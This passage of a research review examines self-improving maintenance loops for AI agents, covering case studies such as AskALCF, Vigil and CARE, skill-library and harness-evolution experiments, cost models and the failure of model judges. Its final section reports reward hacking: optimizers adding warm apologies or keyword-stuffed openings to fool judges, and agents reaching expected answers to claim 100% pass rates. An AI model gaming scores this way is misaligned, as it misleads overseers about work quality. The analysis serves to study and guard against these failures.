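Warp offers benchmarks, which run different configurations on the same tasks and score the results. Warp's *Closing the loop with self-improving cloud software factories* acknowledges that the self-improvement loop is not a true comparison of this kind, and likens it to asking what an intelligent person would change after looking at past results. Warp's *Measure and improve a factory* recommends a benchmark before a team adopts a change, but in its diagram the loop's own proposals go straight to human review. Cost may be one reason, since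 a proposed change can be as small as one sentence in a skill. A benchmark shown by Warp, which compared three configurations, took 21 hours of agent time and cost about $330.

The published evidence for Warp's loop consists mainly of examples and merged changes. It comes from Warp and from Anthropic, whose models Warp uses. A merge shows that a reviewer found the change convincing, which is weaker evidence than a measured improvement.

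### AskALCF and the question of who should repair what

The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility, which runs supercomputers for researchers in the United States, has an assistant that answers users' questions. It searches a collection of technical documents (the corpus) for relevant passages, and a language model uses them to write an answer. *AskALCF* (Jiang, Keceli and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built around this assistant that focuses mostly on diagnosis.

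Suppose a user asks how to reach the internet from a job on Aurora, one of the facility's supercomputers, and gets a wrong answer. The relevant page may not exist, the search may have returned a page about another machine, or the model may have misread the right page. Each fault would need a different team to fix it, so a low quality score alone isn't enough to decide what to do.

AskALCF separates them with two questions about sufficiency:

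- Did the passages that the search returned contain enough to answer the user?
- Does the corpus contain enough anywhere?

If the corpus lacks the information, somebody has to write the missing page. If the corpus has the information but the returned passages don't, retrieval has failed. If the passages were sufficient, the system examines how the model used them.

The system judges retrieval using the query and passages from the real conversation. To judge the corpus, it also tries reworded queries and keyword searches to find out what the corpus contains. It breaks a complex question into separate requirements and checks each essential one. The model that judges sufficiency never sees the assistant's answer, because a badly written reply might lead it to judge the passages insufficient.

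An ordered list of 28 rules combines this evidence with other checks, and the first rule that matches decides the outcome. Five outcomes name a cause and send the failure to the people who can repair it:

| Cause | Typical evidence | Who repairs it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Neither the returned passages nor the corpus can answer the question. | Documentation team |
| Retrieval | The corpus can answer it, but the search didn't return the right passages. | Retrieval team |
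| Prompt | The answer is about the wrong system, or the assistant failed to ask for a missing detail. | Owners of the prompt |
| Model | The passages were sufficient, but the answer contradicts them or cites a file that doesn't exist. | Team that runs the model |
| Tools | A tool or service failed. | Platform team |

The rules check for tool failures first, so that nobody blames the model for an outage. The sufficiency questions come before the checks on the answer's quality, because an answer written from the wrong passages will usually be incomplete or incorrect. Checking quality first would lead people to blame the model for search errors.

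The outcome can also be "no failure", which requires positive evidence that the answer was sound, or "unknown", which means that the evidence doesn't support any cause. A separate agent then does its own search of the corpus and audits the result. It can overturn the decision only for seven kinds of rule whose evidence it can check, and people review disputed or uncertain cases.

#### Did the diagnosis improve?

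Jiang and colleagues ran the system on 2,174 answers by the support assistant, before and after a round of improvements to the diagnostic rules and prompts. The number of answers it could not attribute fell from 900 (41.4%) to 309 (14.2%).

Most of the gain came from filling in missing evidence. In the earlier run, the system had labelled 684 turns unknown because the retrieval test returned no verdict. With a revised test, it attributed 150 of these to missing knowledge, 147 to retrieval and 75 to the prompt. It judged another 198 healthy, so they had been wrongly counted as failures.

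A system can reduce its unknowns by guessing more, so the new attributions also need checking. Four domain experts provided reference labels for 150 turns. The system agreed with them on 108 turns before the improvements and 123 afterwards, a rise from 72% to 82%. But the developers had used 98 of these turns to design the changes. On the other 52, which they had kept hidden, agreement rose from 35 turns to 40. Even if the changes made none of those 52 turns worse, a gain of five falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Another limitation is that about two thirds of the 150 turns had a label from only one expert.

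The team's method of choosing changes gives some reason for confidence. For each one, a person named in advance which turns the change should correct and which it should leave alone. The team accepted three changes and rejected nine. It also tried rewording a prompt without altering its meaning, which alone changed the outcome of 9 of 171 turns in one test and 11 in another. Without that comparison, the team could easily have mistaken random variation for progress.

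#### From diagnosis to repair

Jiang and colleagues then tested one repair to a prompt and one to the documentation, both outside the live system.

The assistant often asked users for clarification when the passages already contained the answer, so the prompt was revised to stop this. With Claude Opus 4.8, the number of clarifying questions in 288 conversations fell from 145 with the old prompt to 101 with the revised one. But a second run of the old prompt produced only 128, so a fair estimate of the effect is 27 fewer questions, not 44. The number of cases in which the assistant should have asked and didn't also rose from 4 to 9. An organisation that measured only the unwanted questions would have missed this increase. Results with GPT-5.6 showed the same pattern.

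For the other repair, the team wrote a page that the corpus lacked, about AI coding assistants. When the model received the page directly, the share of expected facts in its answers rose from 7.0% to 20.2%. With an unrelated page of the same size, the share was 6.0%. The increase probably overstates the benefit in normal use, because the experiment skipped the search that would have to find the page.

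Search was the bigger problem, because 76% of the facts missing from the passages the model received were already in the corpus. Adding documentation would have been the wrong fix for most of these gaps, which is a strong practical reason to ask the two sufficiency questions separately.

When Jiang and colleagues published their results, the software could draft knowledge changes and open them for review, but no approved change had yet entered the live corpus and become searchable. AskALCF is good evidence that a loop can usefully diagnose real failures, but not yet that the full loop improves the service.

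### Changing the knowledge base or the model

ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, has gone further with automation. Its Vigil system joins support chats on the company's cloud platform after a human analyst has taken over from the first-line bot. Vigil answers the questions it can and edits its own knowledge base of documents and past answers. It bases these edits mainly on what the analyst goes on to tell the customer (Liu, He and Zhang, 2026, *Help Without Being Asked*).

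If Vigil has no answer, it waits for the analyst's solution and saves it. It also saves content from documents linked in the chat. When Vigil does answer, the customer or analyst can click a button to accept the reply. If nobody does, a language model compares the reply with the rest of the conversation. If the analyst agrees with the reply, the model keeps the entry behind it. The model deletes the entry if it was wrong or unsuitable, and updates it if the difference is small.

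In one case, Vigil had learned from a chat that an upload error came from the way a program encoded file names. Another customer with the same error didn't accept this solution. This time the cause was a bug in one version of a software kit, so Vigil added that condition to the entry.

New entries go live without a test or a person's approval, and Vigil corrects them later if they cause trouble. This is nearly the opposite of AWS's principle of validating before deployment. The advantage is that Vigil can use new information much sooner than a weekly review would allow. During a machine failure in June 2025, it learned a temporary workaround from one chat and gave it to another customer later the same day, before an analyst had replied.

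The evidence is weaker when nobody comments. Vigil keeps an entry if the conversation moves on, so a customer who gives up can count as a sign that the answer was right. Liu and colleagues chose this approach because users often ignore the button even when an answer helps, and an earlier design that relied on clicks discarded good entries.

By January 2026, Vigil had processed 131,433 support chats and collected 272,325 knowledge entries. In a test on 300 chats, 59.1% of its answers were correct with the model that ByteDance uses in production. The same model without the self-improvement system scored 15.4%, but it had no company knowledge, so most of the gap may come from having a knowledge base. A version that collected knowledge but didn't review its answers scored 40.9%, which suggests that the review is valuable. However, another language model marked the answers.

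CARE, a customer-service system at Meituan's food-delivery business Keeta, changes its model's weights. The company wanted to replace GPT-5.4 with a smaller model of its own. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team first trained that model on past conversations, then let it serve part of the live traffic so that it could learn from its own failures.

An external model inspects these conversations around the clock, and an independent reviewer has to confirm each failure. The system then looks for the cause. If a skill, prompt or tool was at fault, the people responsible for it repair it, and the case stays out of the training data because training on it would teach the model to work around a broken tool.

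If the model was at fault, CARE cuts the conversation at the first wrong decision and creates a correction using only information available to the model at that moment. For example, if a delivery tool reported only that an order was "not picked up", and the model told the customer that the food was still being prepared, the correction removes that claim. It can't add the order's true status if that became available only later.

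Training then uses two copies of the same model. One copy, the student, writes a new reply using only the information available at the time of the original reply. The other, the teacher, also sees the diagnosis and the correction, and training moves the student's word choices towards the teacher's. The model does not get these hints in live use.

Policy changes need special care. In the shop, refusing a refund on day 45 was correct under the 30-day policy but wrong under the 60-day one. CARE therefore judges each failure by the policy in force at the time. It also mixes cases from several policy versions in training, which aims to teach the model to follow whichever policy it receives rather than memorise one.

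A new version must score at least as well as the current one in simulated conversations and perform well enough in a live comparison with GPT-5.4, and a person must approve it. Over five rounds, the share of test conversations with a confirmed failure fell from 6.42% to 1.97%, compared with 4.60% for GPT-5.4. User satisfaction rose from 4.6 percentage points below GPT-5.4's to 1.7 points above it.

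These are the strongest results among the four deployments, partly because they include the reactions of real customers. They are less clearly an example of self-improvement because, as Jiang and colleagues point out, an external model finds and diagnoses the failures and the loop is not autonomous. The 1.97% is a minimum, since it leaves out failures that the inspection missed or couldn't confirm. On the simulated tasks, accuracy rose only from 93.0% to 94.1% and remained below GPT-5.4's.

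## When does proactive maintenance pay, and how large are the gains?

An improvement loop costs money every month, whether or not anything has broken. It pays if the losses it prevents exceed its running costs and the damage from its own bad edits. This is most likely in an organisation with many components that often break and cause expensive failures. For components that already work, the measured gains are often only a few percentage points, and one careful test showed no gain.

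### The efficiency argument

A fault costs money until it is fixed, so an organisation that finds it after four days instead of thirty avoids most of the loss. Early detection matters most for silent faults, such as an outdated refund period, because they can last for months.

Proactive repairs can also take less staff time. An employee who starts from a complaint has to find the conversation, reproduce the problem and work out which component caused it. A maintenance loop already has the traces and can attach a draft edit, so the employee mostly has to review that edit. Early repairs also leave fewer wrongly refused customers to compensate.

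Lessons can also be reused. *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (Kang, Mikolajczyk and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that handles a customer's return by working out through trial and error which tools to use and which eligibility rules apply. The agent loses this knowledge when the session ends and has to rediscover it for the next return. If a loop saves the procedure as a skill, the agent can use it for every later return.

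Finally, much of a loop's cost is fixed. A company needs software that collects traces, a set of test conversations and someone to look after both, and these cost about the same for 50 components as for 500.

To get these savings, the company has to pay for checks on components that turn out to be sound, and some of the loop's edits will make a working component worse.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented only to show how the costs interact. An organisation has 200 components, and a tenth of them go bad each month. A bad component costs $400 for each month it stays in use.

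Under reactive maintenance, someone notices each fault after a month, and each repair costs $400. Under proactive maintenance, the organisation pays $5,000 a month to run the loop and $20 per component for weekly checks. A fault lasts half a week on average, roughly an eighth of a month, and a repair costs $100. The loop makes 60 edits a month, and 5% of them do $800 of harm each.

| Monthly cost | Reactive | Proactive |
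|---|---|---|
| Running the loop | none | $5,000 |
| Checks | none | 200 × $20 = $4,000 |
| Losses before repair | 20 × $400 = $8,000 | 20 × $400 × ⅛ = $1,000 |
| Repairs | 20 × $400 = $8,000 | 20 × $100 = $2,000 |
| Harmful edits | none | 60 × 5% × $800 = $2,400 |
| **Total** | **$16,000** | **$14,400** |

The loop saves $1,600 a month. In general, the monthly saving is

S = N × [f × (c × t + r) − k − e × h × H] − F.

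- N is the number of components, and f is the share that go bad each month (0.1).
- c is the monthly cost of a bad component ($400), t is how much sooner the loop finds it (⅞ of a month), and r is how much cheaper the repair is ($300).
- k is the cost of checking one component ($20).
- e is the number of edits per component (60/200 = 0.3), h is the share of edits that do harm (0.05), and H is the cost of a harmful edit ($800).
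- F is the fixed cost ($5,000).

Finding and repairing faults sooner saves 0.1 × ($350 + $300) = $65 per component. Checks cost $20 and harmful edits cost $12, which leaves $33. With a fixed cost of $5,000, the loop breaks even at 5,000/33, or about 152 components. With 100 components it would lose $1,700 a month, and with 1,000 it would save $28,000.

The result also depends on the quality of the edits. With no harmful edits, proactive maintenance would cost $12,000 in total, $4,000 less than reactive maintenance. Five harmful edits at $800 each would cancel this saving. For 200 components, the break-even rate of harmful edits is therefore 5 in 60, or 8.3%, compared with the 5% assumed here.

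The example also assumes that the loop finds every fault, which is optimistic. Each fault found saves $650, while the loop's fixed cost, checks and harmful edits come to $11,400 a month, so it has to find at least 18 faults to break even. In Fan and colleagues' live test, SkillGuard, the system for detecting drift, found 12 of 22 drifted skills. At that rate, the loop would find about 11 of its 20 faults and lose more than $4,000 a month.

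Another problem is that only 20 of the loop's 60 edits repair faults, while the other 40 are attempts to improve components that already work. On average, two of these 40 do harm, costing $1,600 in total, and the example assumes the 40 edits bring no benefit. If the loop left working components alone, its monthly saving would double to $3,200. The extra edits are worth making only if they bring in more than $40 each on average. Most of the published evidence concerns edits of this kind, meant to improve an agent rather than repair a known fault.

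### Maintaining a skill library

*SkillOps* (Song, Pu and Zhao, 2026) tested library maintenance fairly directly. Its system scores each skill on how often it helps, how often it fails, whether it duplicates another skill, whether its output fits the skills that use it, and whether it checks its own result. The system then follows fixed rules to merge duplicates, repair or retire failing skills, add missing checks, and add adapters that convert one skill's output into the form the next skill expects.

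The test used 185 tasks from a text-based household game, a library of 200 skills and GPT-4o-mini. The full system completed 79.5% of the tasks, compared with 71.9% without library maintenance. With 1,000 skills, the figures were 80.0% and 72.4%. A full maintenance pass over 2,000 skills took less than a second on an ordinary processor and needed almost no calls to a language model.

Most organisations should probably expect a gain smaller than 7.6 points, though a gain that large would easily justify spending so little. When Song and colleagues gave the cleaned library to seven other agents, success rose by 0 to 2.9 points. This test is closer to what a company would do, since a company would normally keep its own agent. Agents that chose skills by search gained 1.0 to 2.9 points, while one that asked a language model to choose gained only 0.5.

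The 79.5% success rate also depends heavily on SkillOps's planner, which chooses skills and fits them together during a task. Without the planner, success fell to 15.7%. Other results are hard to interpret. For example, switching off only the adapters reduced success to 13.2%, far below the result without any library maintenance, presumably because the agent also inserts adapters while it works.

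The experiment has other limits. GPT-4o-mini is an old model, the game accepts only one exact sequence of actions for each task, and more than half of the skills in the larger libraries were deliberately damaged copies. At 2,000 skills, SkillOps scored 31 points higher than the next-best method, but the competing methods worked without the correct details of each task. At 200 skills, removing these details lowered the best competitor's score from 70.6% to 51.0%.

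We also know little about how quickly a neglected library loses value in live use. Li lists collapse without maintenance among reported failures, but notes that benchmarks often measure only final performance, not how a library changes over time. The best evidence that repairs can bring large gains is still the small experiment by Duan and colleagues, in which up-to-date skills raised GPT-5.4's average score by almost half.

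### Learning new skills from past work

Kang and colleagues, at MIT and Microsoft, studied whether skills written from old traces help with new tasks. They tested GPT-5.4 on two benchmarks of business work. They used 514 support tasks from ThinkingBox-Bench, which covers banking, consulting, car insurance, retail and hotel booking. The other benchmark, APEX-Agents, has 480 tasks in investment banking, law and management consulting.

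Researchers had a model write skills from traces of earlier runs, then tested the skills on tasks that none of the traces came from. They gave the model only successful runs, a labelled mix of successes and failures, or the same mix without labels. They also varied whether the skill was a workflow, which lists steps in order, or a description of the customers, records and rules involved, which leaves the order of the steps to the agent.

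On ThinkingBox-Bench, the agent completed 48.9% of tasks without skills. The best skills were workflows written from labelled successes and failures, which added 3.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 6.1). On APEX-Agents, the largest gain was 1.6 percentage points on a baseline of 26.6%, and it was no longer statistically significant after correction for six comparisons.

Without labels showing which runs succeeded, no overall gain was clearly above zero on either benchmark. The four estimates ranged from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 1.0. On ThinkingBox-Bench, skills from labelled traces scored 3.1 points higher than skills from the same traces without labels. The need for labels is a serious limitation because companies often don't have them. Privacy rules may prevent companies from inspecting conversations, or there may be too many conversations to grade.

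Results also varied by domain. In retail, the closest match to the online shop, workflow skills from labelled traces added 7.1 points to a baseline of 51.0%, while those from unlabelled traces made no clear difference. In car insurance, the unlabelled traces produced the better workflow skills. One likely reason is that the model overgeneralised from a labelled case in which a customer in one state had to sign a form, and wrote a skill that required the form in other states too. With that skill, the agent failed all five attempts at a task that it completed four times out of five with the skill from unlabelled traces. With this many comparisons, some differences between domains will be due to chance.

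The value of a gain this size depends on how many requests the agent handles. At 10,000 requests a month, 3.8 points would mean 380 more successes, but at 200 it would mean about eight, which probably wouldn't cover the cost of a loop.

As with a change of model, an average gain from skills can hide tasks that got worse. Tank and Nama (2026), in *The Regression Tax*, compared agents with and without skills on 486 office tasks, which were either questions about financial documents or spreadsheet edits. They tested three skill libraries with each of three combinations of model and harness, which gave 18 comparisons across the two kinds of task. In total, 553 failures became passes with skills and 324 passes became failures, so the regressions cancelled 59% of the gains.

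Only three of the 18 net improvements remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. All three came from Claude Sonnet 4.6 on spreadsheets, where skills raised the pass rate from 70.2% to between 81% and 82%.

Tank and Nama also examined the 81 regressions on the financial questions. In 59, the agent followed a skill's procedure and used the wrong input, such as the wrong table, although it had read the task correctly without the skill. In another 14, the agent didn't open any skill, but the skills' names and descriptions, which are always in its context, appear to have changed what it did. A team that reviewed only runs in which the agent loaded the new skill would miss this kind of regression.

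The 59% is probably too high as a measure of harm, because Tank and Nama ran each task only once per condition. An agent may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next even if nothing has changed, and these flips add to both the gains and the regressions. The net improvement of 229 is more reliable, since random flips should roughly cancel out.

### Improving the whole harness

Some of the largest reported gains come from loops that can edit most of a harness. In *Self-Harness*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three models diagnose their own failures and propose small changes to their harnesses. The loop tested each change on a set of tasks whose traces the model could see and on a held-out set, and accepted it if at least one score rose and neither fell.

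The final harness scored higher on both sets in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. GLM-5 improved most on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks that span several applications, where its overall pass rate rose from 44.4% to 85.0%. Its gain on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software bugs, was much smaller. Its pass rate on the held-out set there rose from 48.5% to 50.0%, which is one extra pass in 66 attempts.

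The loop rejected every change that lowered the held-out score, so the held-out tasks were no longer an independent test, and the nine-out-of-nine result is less impressive than it sounds. This selection can't plausibly explain a 40-point rise, but it could explain the smallest ones. Zhang and colleagues also started from a minimal harness with a short prompt and basic tools, which left more room for improvement than a company's tuned harness would.

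Shah and Kathrotia compared two ways of making such edits on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of software bugs. In a full rewrite, the optimizer changed all four parts of the harness at once, with no validation and no token limit. In the gated version, it changed one part at a time, and each edit had to pass validation and stay within a token limit. They developed the harnesses with Gemini 3.8 Flash and transferred them unchanged to a stronger model, Gemini 4 Argon.

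| Method | Solved with Gemini 3.8 Flash | Tokens per task | Solved with Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 2 of 40 | 114,800 | 4 of 40 |
| Best of three attempts | 2 of 40 | 237,600 | not tested |
| Added written rules only | 1 of 40 | 60,500 | 6 of 40 |
| Full rewrite | 17 of 40 | 451,600 | 12 of 40 |
| Gated edits, one part at a time | 16 of 40 | 46,700 | 15 of 40 |

The two edited harnesses solved similar numbers of bugs, and 40 tasks were too few to show which was better, but the rewritten harness used almost ten times as many tokens as the gated one. The rewrite had raised the agent's step limit from 12 to 28, and old file contents piled up in the context. The gated harness kept the limit of 12, shortened old outputs and stopped the agent from finishing before its change had passed a test run.

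This is good evidence that an unrestricted loop can succeed but have a high running cost. It doesn't show which safeguard made the difference, because the gated version differed in several ways and used 100 trial runs, compared with 24 for the rewrite.

The written rules failed. One told the agent never to finish with an empty or untested change, yet on the 20 tasks from an unfamiliar project, the share it finished without verification rose from 15% to 30%. Ursekar and colleagues found that automated optimizers tend to edit prompts, but prompts would have been the least useful thing to change here.

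#### Would repeated attempts work better?

A loop uses a lot of computing power to test its edits, and an organisation could instead use that power to try each task several times. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* that earlier studies did not compare these two uses. They gave each method five rounds on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 and averaged the results over Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini.

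| Method | Solved without access to tests | Solved with access to tests |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt with the original harness | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five independent attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Repeated revision of one answer | 69.3% | 76.9% |
| Evolving the harness | 67.4% | 69.7% |

Without tests, the model had to judge its own work, and evolving the harness did slightly worse than leaving it alone. With tests, five independent attempts did far better than the evolved harness, but the comparison in the last column is uneven because a task counts as solved if any of the five attempts passed, while the evolved harness gets only one attempt. If any success during the search counts, harness evolution solved 79.0% of tasks, still below the 82.0% for five independent attempts.

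The result on new tasks is more worrying for maintenance. Wang and colleagues evolved the harness on 45 tasks, used 10 others to choose the best version and tested it on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2% both before and after. A test on 34 tasks could easily miss a gain of a few points, but it would probably have shown a large one.

Repeated attempts aren't always a practical alternative to improving the harness. A coding agent can write five patches and keep one that passes the tests, but a support agent can't issue a refund five times without paying the customer more than once. Making five attempts also costs about five times as much on every future task, whereas the search for a better harness is needed only once. The better harness has this advantage only if the improvement carries over to new tasks, which didn't happen in this experiment.

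Wang and colleagues found clear benefits in long games. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar visual games, letting the agent edit its full harness raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 43.3 to 77.5 for the same number of actions. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the score rose from 21.1 to 38.2. On five simulation games, the average gains were 6.4 points for Claude Opus 4.8 and 3.9 for GPT-5.4. The agent adapted its harness to one game while playing it and received constant feedback, which is more like learning on the job during a long project than maintaining a refund skill for thousands of short chats.

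#### Which models benefit?

These studies probably disagree partly because they used different models. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (Lin, Wu et al., 2026) found that mid-strength models gain the most from an improved harness. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3-235B gained 19.3 points, while the weaker Qwen3-32B gained 4.4 and the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 gained 2.6. Strong models already solved most of what they could. Qwen3-32B often failed to use the new material, loading the skills in only 25% of cases, compared with about 96% for strong models.

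Consistent with this pattern, Zhang and colleagues mostly found large gains with mid-range models, while Wang and colleagues found none on new command-line tasks with mostly stronger models. A company that already uses the best available model should therefore expect less from general improvements to its harness, except perhaps on long and unfamiliar work. Lin and colleagues' figures are probably a little high, because each is the best result from three optimizers, and picking the best of several noisy results tends to favour lucky ones.

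The choice of optimizer mattered much less, changing the average gain by at most 3.1 points on any benchmark. On SkillsBench, edits by the small Qwen3.5-9B added 3.8 points, compared with 2.3 for edits by Claude Opus 4.6. An organisation could reasonably start with an inexpensive optimizer and spend more on the model that does the work.

### How noise can look like progress

The same agent can pass a task today and fail it tomorrow, because a model's output is partly random and the services around it change. In a pilot by Kang and colleagues, an agent without skills passed 33.8% of attempts at 24 consulting tasks in earlier runs and 25.8% in a later one. That 8-point fall is larger than any overall gain from skills in their study. A team that had edited a skill between the two measurements would probably have blamed the edit for the fall, and a similar rise would have made a useless edit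 look excellent.

Testing many versions makes the problem worse. Suppose the shop's agent has a 90% chance of settling each of 100 test chats correctly, and the loop tries 20 new wordings of the refund skill, none of which makes a difference. Luck alone will move each version's score by about three points either way, and the best of the 20 will score about 95% on average. A loop that keeps the highest scorer would report a 5-point gain, but the agent would still settle only 90% of real customers' chats correctly.

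A significance test doesn't solve this if the loop runs it on every edit. If each useless edit has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A held-out set helps only while the loop doesn't use it to choose edits. If the loop accepts or rejects edits using the same 100 chats every week, it gradually selects wordings that happen to suit those chats. To measure the real gain, the team needs a separate set of chats that hasn't influenced any decision.

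It also helps to alternate between testing the old and new versions, so that a busy server or a change to the hosted model affects both. *BOXBOX* (2026), a paper about loops that work on software performance, describes a loop that updated its own guidance to require alternating measurements whenever an apparent gain is close to the noise.

Even with these precautions, small gains take many test runs to confirm. A team would need roughly 2,700 independent runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 48.9% to 52.7%, the best result on ThinkingBox-Bench. Testing both versions on the same tasks can reduce this number, but 100 test chats would be far too few. These calculations also assume every score is correct, which is doubtful when a model does the grading.

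Repairs to definite faults are much easier to verify. If the agent refuses every valid refund between day 31 and day 60, ten test chats are enough to show that a corrected skill works. This is another reason for a loop to focus on broken components.

### Why a loop may not pay over a short period

The worked example assumes the loop is already running. Building one costs extra, because someone has to connect it to the traces, write the test cases and set up the approvals. If this work cost $12,000 (another invented figure), the saving of $1,600 a month would repay it in seven and a half months. An organisation that expected to replace its agents within six months would do better to repair faults as they came up.

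A new maintenance loop also has the least to do at the start, because recently written components should still match their tools and policies, and there are few traces to learn from. Small gains may also take too long to measure. An agent that handles 200 requests a month would need more than a year of live traffic to complete 2,700 runs of a single version, so the team would have to pay for simulated runs instead.

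Changing models regularly can also shorten an edit's useful life, because some edits suit only one model's habits. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the loop added an instruction for MiniMax M2.5 to create its output files early and one for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B not to repeat failed commands. A new model might need neither instruction. Shah and Kathrotia's gated harness, however, also worked well on a stronger model without further changes.

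Maintenance can recover its computing costs quickly when an agent handles many tasks and wastes many tokens on each. Shah and Kathrotia's gated harness used about 68,000 fewer tokens per task than the starting one, and they calculate that these savings covered the cost of all 100 trial runs in under 100 tasks. But their starting harness used most of its steps to re-read large files, so it had an unusual amount of waste to remove. The calculation also leaves out the time people spend setting up and supervising a loop.

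No published study seems to compare the full cost of reactive and proactive maintenance in one organisation over several months. But a company can estimate its own figures with fairly little effort by recording for two or three months how many components fail, how long each fault lasts and what each repair costs. If its other costs match those in the worked example, fewer than 18 faults a month would be a good reason not to build the loop.

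## What goes wrong when a model judges the changes?

An improvement loop is useful only if it can distinguish good edits from bad ones. For work that a program can't check, such as a support chat or a contract review, the loop usually relies on a judge, a language model that grades the result. Judges make mistakes. A small mistake is often tolerable in a single grade, but it is much more dangerous in a loop, because the optimizer tries many edits and the loop keeps those that score best, including any that score well only because the judge is wrong.

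### How a small error grows

Suppose the shop tests its support agent on 100 chats (the figures are invented), and the agent settles 85 correctly and 15 wrongly. The judge is accurate except that it passes wrong decisions when the reply contains a warm apology. Five of the 15 wrong replies contain one, so the judge reports a success rate of 90% instead of the true 85%. That is accurate enough for a manager who wants a rough idea of quality.

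The optimizer now proposes two edits. One corrects the refund period, which fixes four failed chats and raises the score to 94%. The other adds an instruction to apologise warmly in every reply. With that instruction, the same 15 customers still get the wrong decision, but the judge passes all 100 chats, so the loop keeps the edit. If the loop accepts only edits that raise the score, it will then reject the refund correction because the score is already 100%.

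The reported score is J = Q + E, where Q is the true success rate and E is the judge's error. An edit changes the score by ΔJ = ΔQ + ΔE. The corrected refund period adds 4 points to Q and the apology adds 10 points to E, but the loop measures only J.

A held-out set gives little protection against a biased judge if the same judge marks it. When many versions are tested on few chats, some edits score well by luck, and testing them on fresh chats shows which ones. But a judge biased towards apologetic replies would pass them in fresh chats too.

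This problem is an example of Goodhart's law: once people use a measure as a target, it stops being a good measure. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) applies the idea to optimizers. If an optimizer can learn what raises a score, and raising the score is easier than doing the job better, it tends to raise the score instead. In the shop, the apology takes one sentence, whereas settling the 15 chats correctly might require changes to several skills.

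### Four ways the score went wrong

Wahi's paper reports on several months of running improvement loops in production for contract analysis, compliance review and code-quality assessment. It describes twelve kinds of failure, although it gives the total as eleven, and sorts them into four classes by where the score went wrong.

#### Biased judgement

The code judge rated software from 1 to 5 and overrated tidy code. One service kept reserving memory without releasing it, which would crash the program under steady use. The judge gave it 4 for robustness, while a human expert gave it 1. The judge also gave 4 to a program that contained live passwords and silently discarded every error, and praised its error handling as defensive. As Wahi points out, the judge had found the relevant code but misjudged it, so telling it to look more carefully wouldn't have helped.

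Other judges were too harsh. One agent, checking a contract clause against a set of rules, flagged a 36-month term with automatic renewal, which broke the rules. The judge failed it for not also flagging a stray semicolon in the clause. In another case, a judge failed a correct explanation because it lacked a particular phrase.

A judge that scores tidy code too highly is especially risky in a loop because its error is always in the same direction. An optimizer could raise its score from the code judge more by adding neat names and comments than by releasing the memory.

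#### Broken scoring software

Wahi also ran a loop to improve the code judge itself. An optimizer rewrote the judge's instructions, and the loop kept the version whose ratings came closest to the reference ratings. It measured closeness by the mean absolute error,

MAE = (1/N) × Σ |ŷᵢ − yᵢ|,

where N is the number of codebases, ŷᵢ is the judge's rating of codebase i and yᵢ is the reference rating. The original judge had an error of 0.96, so it was typically about one point off.

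In an early prototype, the optimizer replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. Without criteria, the judge returned prose with no ratings, so the scoring software entered a 3 for every quality instead of stopping. The human ratings were closer on average to 3 than to the original judge's scattered 4s and 5s, so the error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The loop promoted the placeholder prompt, and only a human audit caught the mistake.

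Every part of this loop worked as its programmers intended. The mistake was to treat a missing rating as an average one, a 3 on the five-point scale. A constant 3 is never more than two points off, so it is hard for a generous judge to be more accurate.

Scoring software can also reject good work. One edit made an agent return its findings as a list, and although the findings were correct, the scoring program expected another format and crashed. Another program compared the passage that an agent quoted (A) with the passage that a human reviewer had marked (B), and required

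|A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B| ≥ 0.5.

If the reviewer marked 60 words and the agent quoted only the 25 that mattered, the overlap would be 25/60, or 0.42, and the agent would fail. A loop that uses this measure favours long quotations over precise ones.

#### Wrong reference answers

The reference answers in Wahi's contract suites came from human reviewers' decisions. A bug in the software that converted those decisions marked some faulty clauses as compliant. One agreement lacked tax clauses that its jurisdiction required, and the agent correctly reported the omission. Because the label was wrong, the judge counted the report as a false alarm.

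The optimizer then treated the correct warning as an error and deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt. The agent agreed with the labels more often but got worse at its job. The deletion, caused by one wrong label, could affect every later contract.

A better judge would not have prevented this, because the judge applied the label faithfully. Test cases go out of date like any other component, and a loop that relies on them will spread their errors. The shop could have the same problem after its policy change. If its test chats still assume a 30-day refund period, the loop will mark a correct 60-day skill as wrong and may change it back.

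#### Higher scores without better work

One of Wahi's judges compared an agent's explanations with those of human reviewers and weighted certain keywords heavily. The optimizer changed the agent's prompt so that every explanation began with a stock opening full of those keywords. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the agent's precision in finding defects didn't change.

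The original 23.1% was probably misleading too, because judges of this kind sometimes marked correct explanations as wrong when they were worded differently. If so, neither figure is a good measure of how well the agent reasoned.

In another case, agents reported a 100% pass rate on a contract suite of 47 test cases, but they had gained access to the expected answers. In a clean environment without that access, the same skill passed 32 of the 47 (68.1%). Wahi found the same pattern on six suites, where the reported score was always 100% and the clean scores ranged from 35.3% to 88.9%.

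A badly written test case exposed the problem. The agents had passed it even though its expected answer treated a full stop in a standard introduction as a fatal violation, which no honest reading of the contract would support.

#### Approval by a second model

Wahi's loops also had a model review the text of each proposed edit. Over about fifty rounds of editing, this reviewer approved six edits that lowered the measured pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. A reviewer can tell from the text whether an edit makes sense, but not how it will change the agent's behaviour.

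The optimizer can also end up tailoring its edits to the reviewer. In these loops, it received the reviewer's objections and could revise its draft up to three times. A draft that passes on the third attempt may be a better edit, or it may only suit this reviewer better. Wahi addresses this by letting mechanical checks and measured results overrule the reviewer's approval.

### Six attempts to improve the judge

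The natural response to a poor judge is to write it a better rubric. Wahi tried this with the code judge on 54 codebases. Exact agreement is the share of codebases for which the judge's score matched the reference rating.

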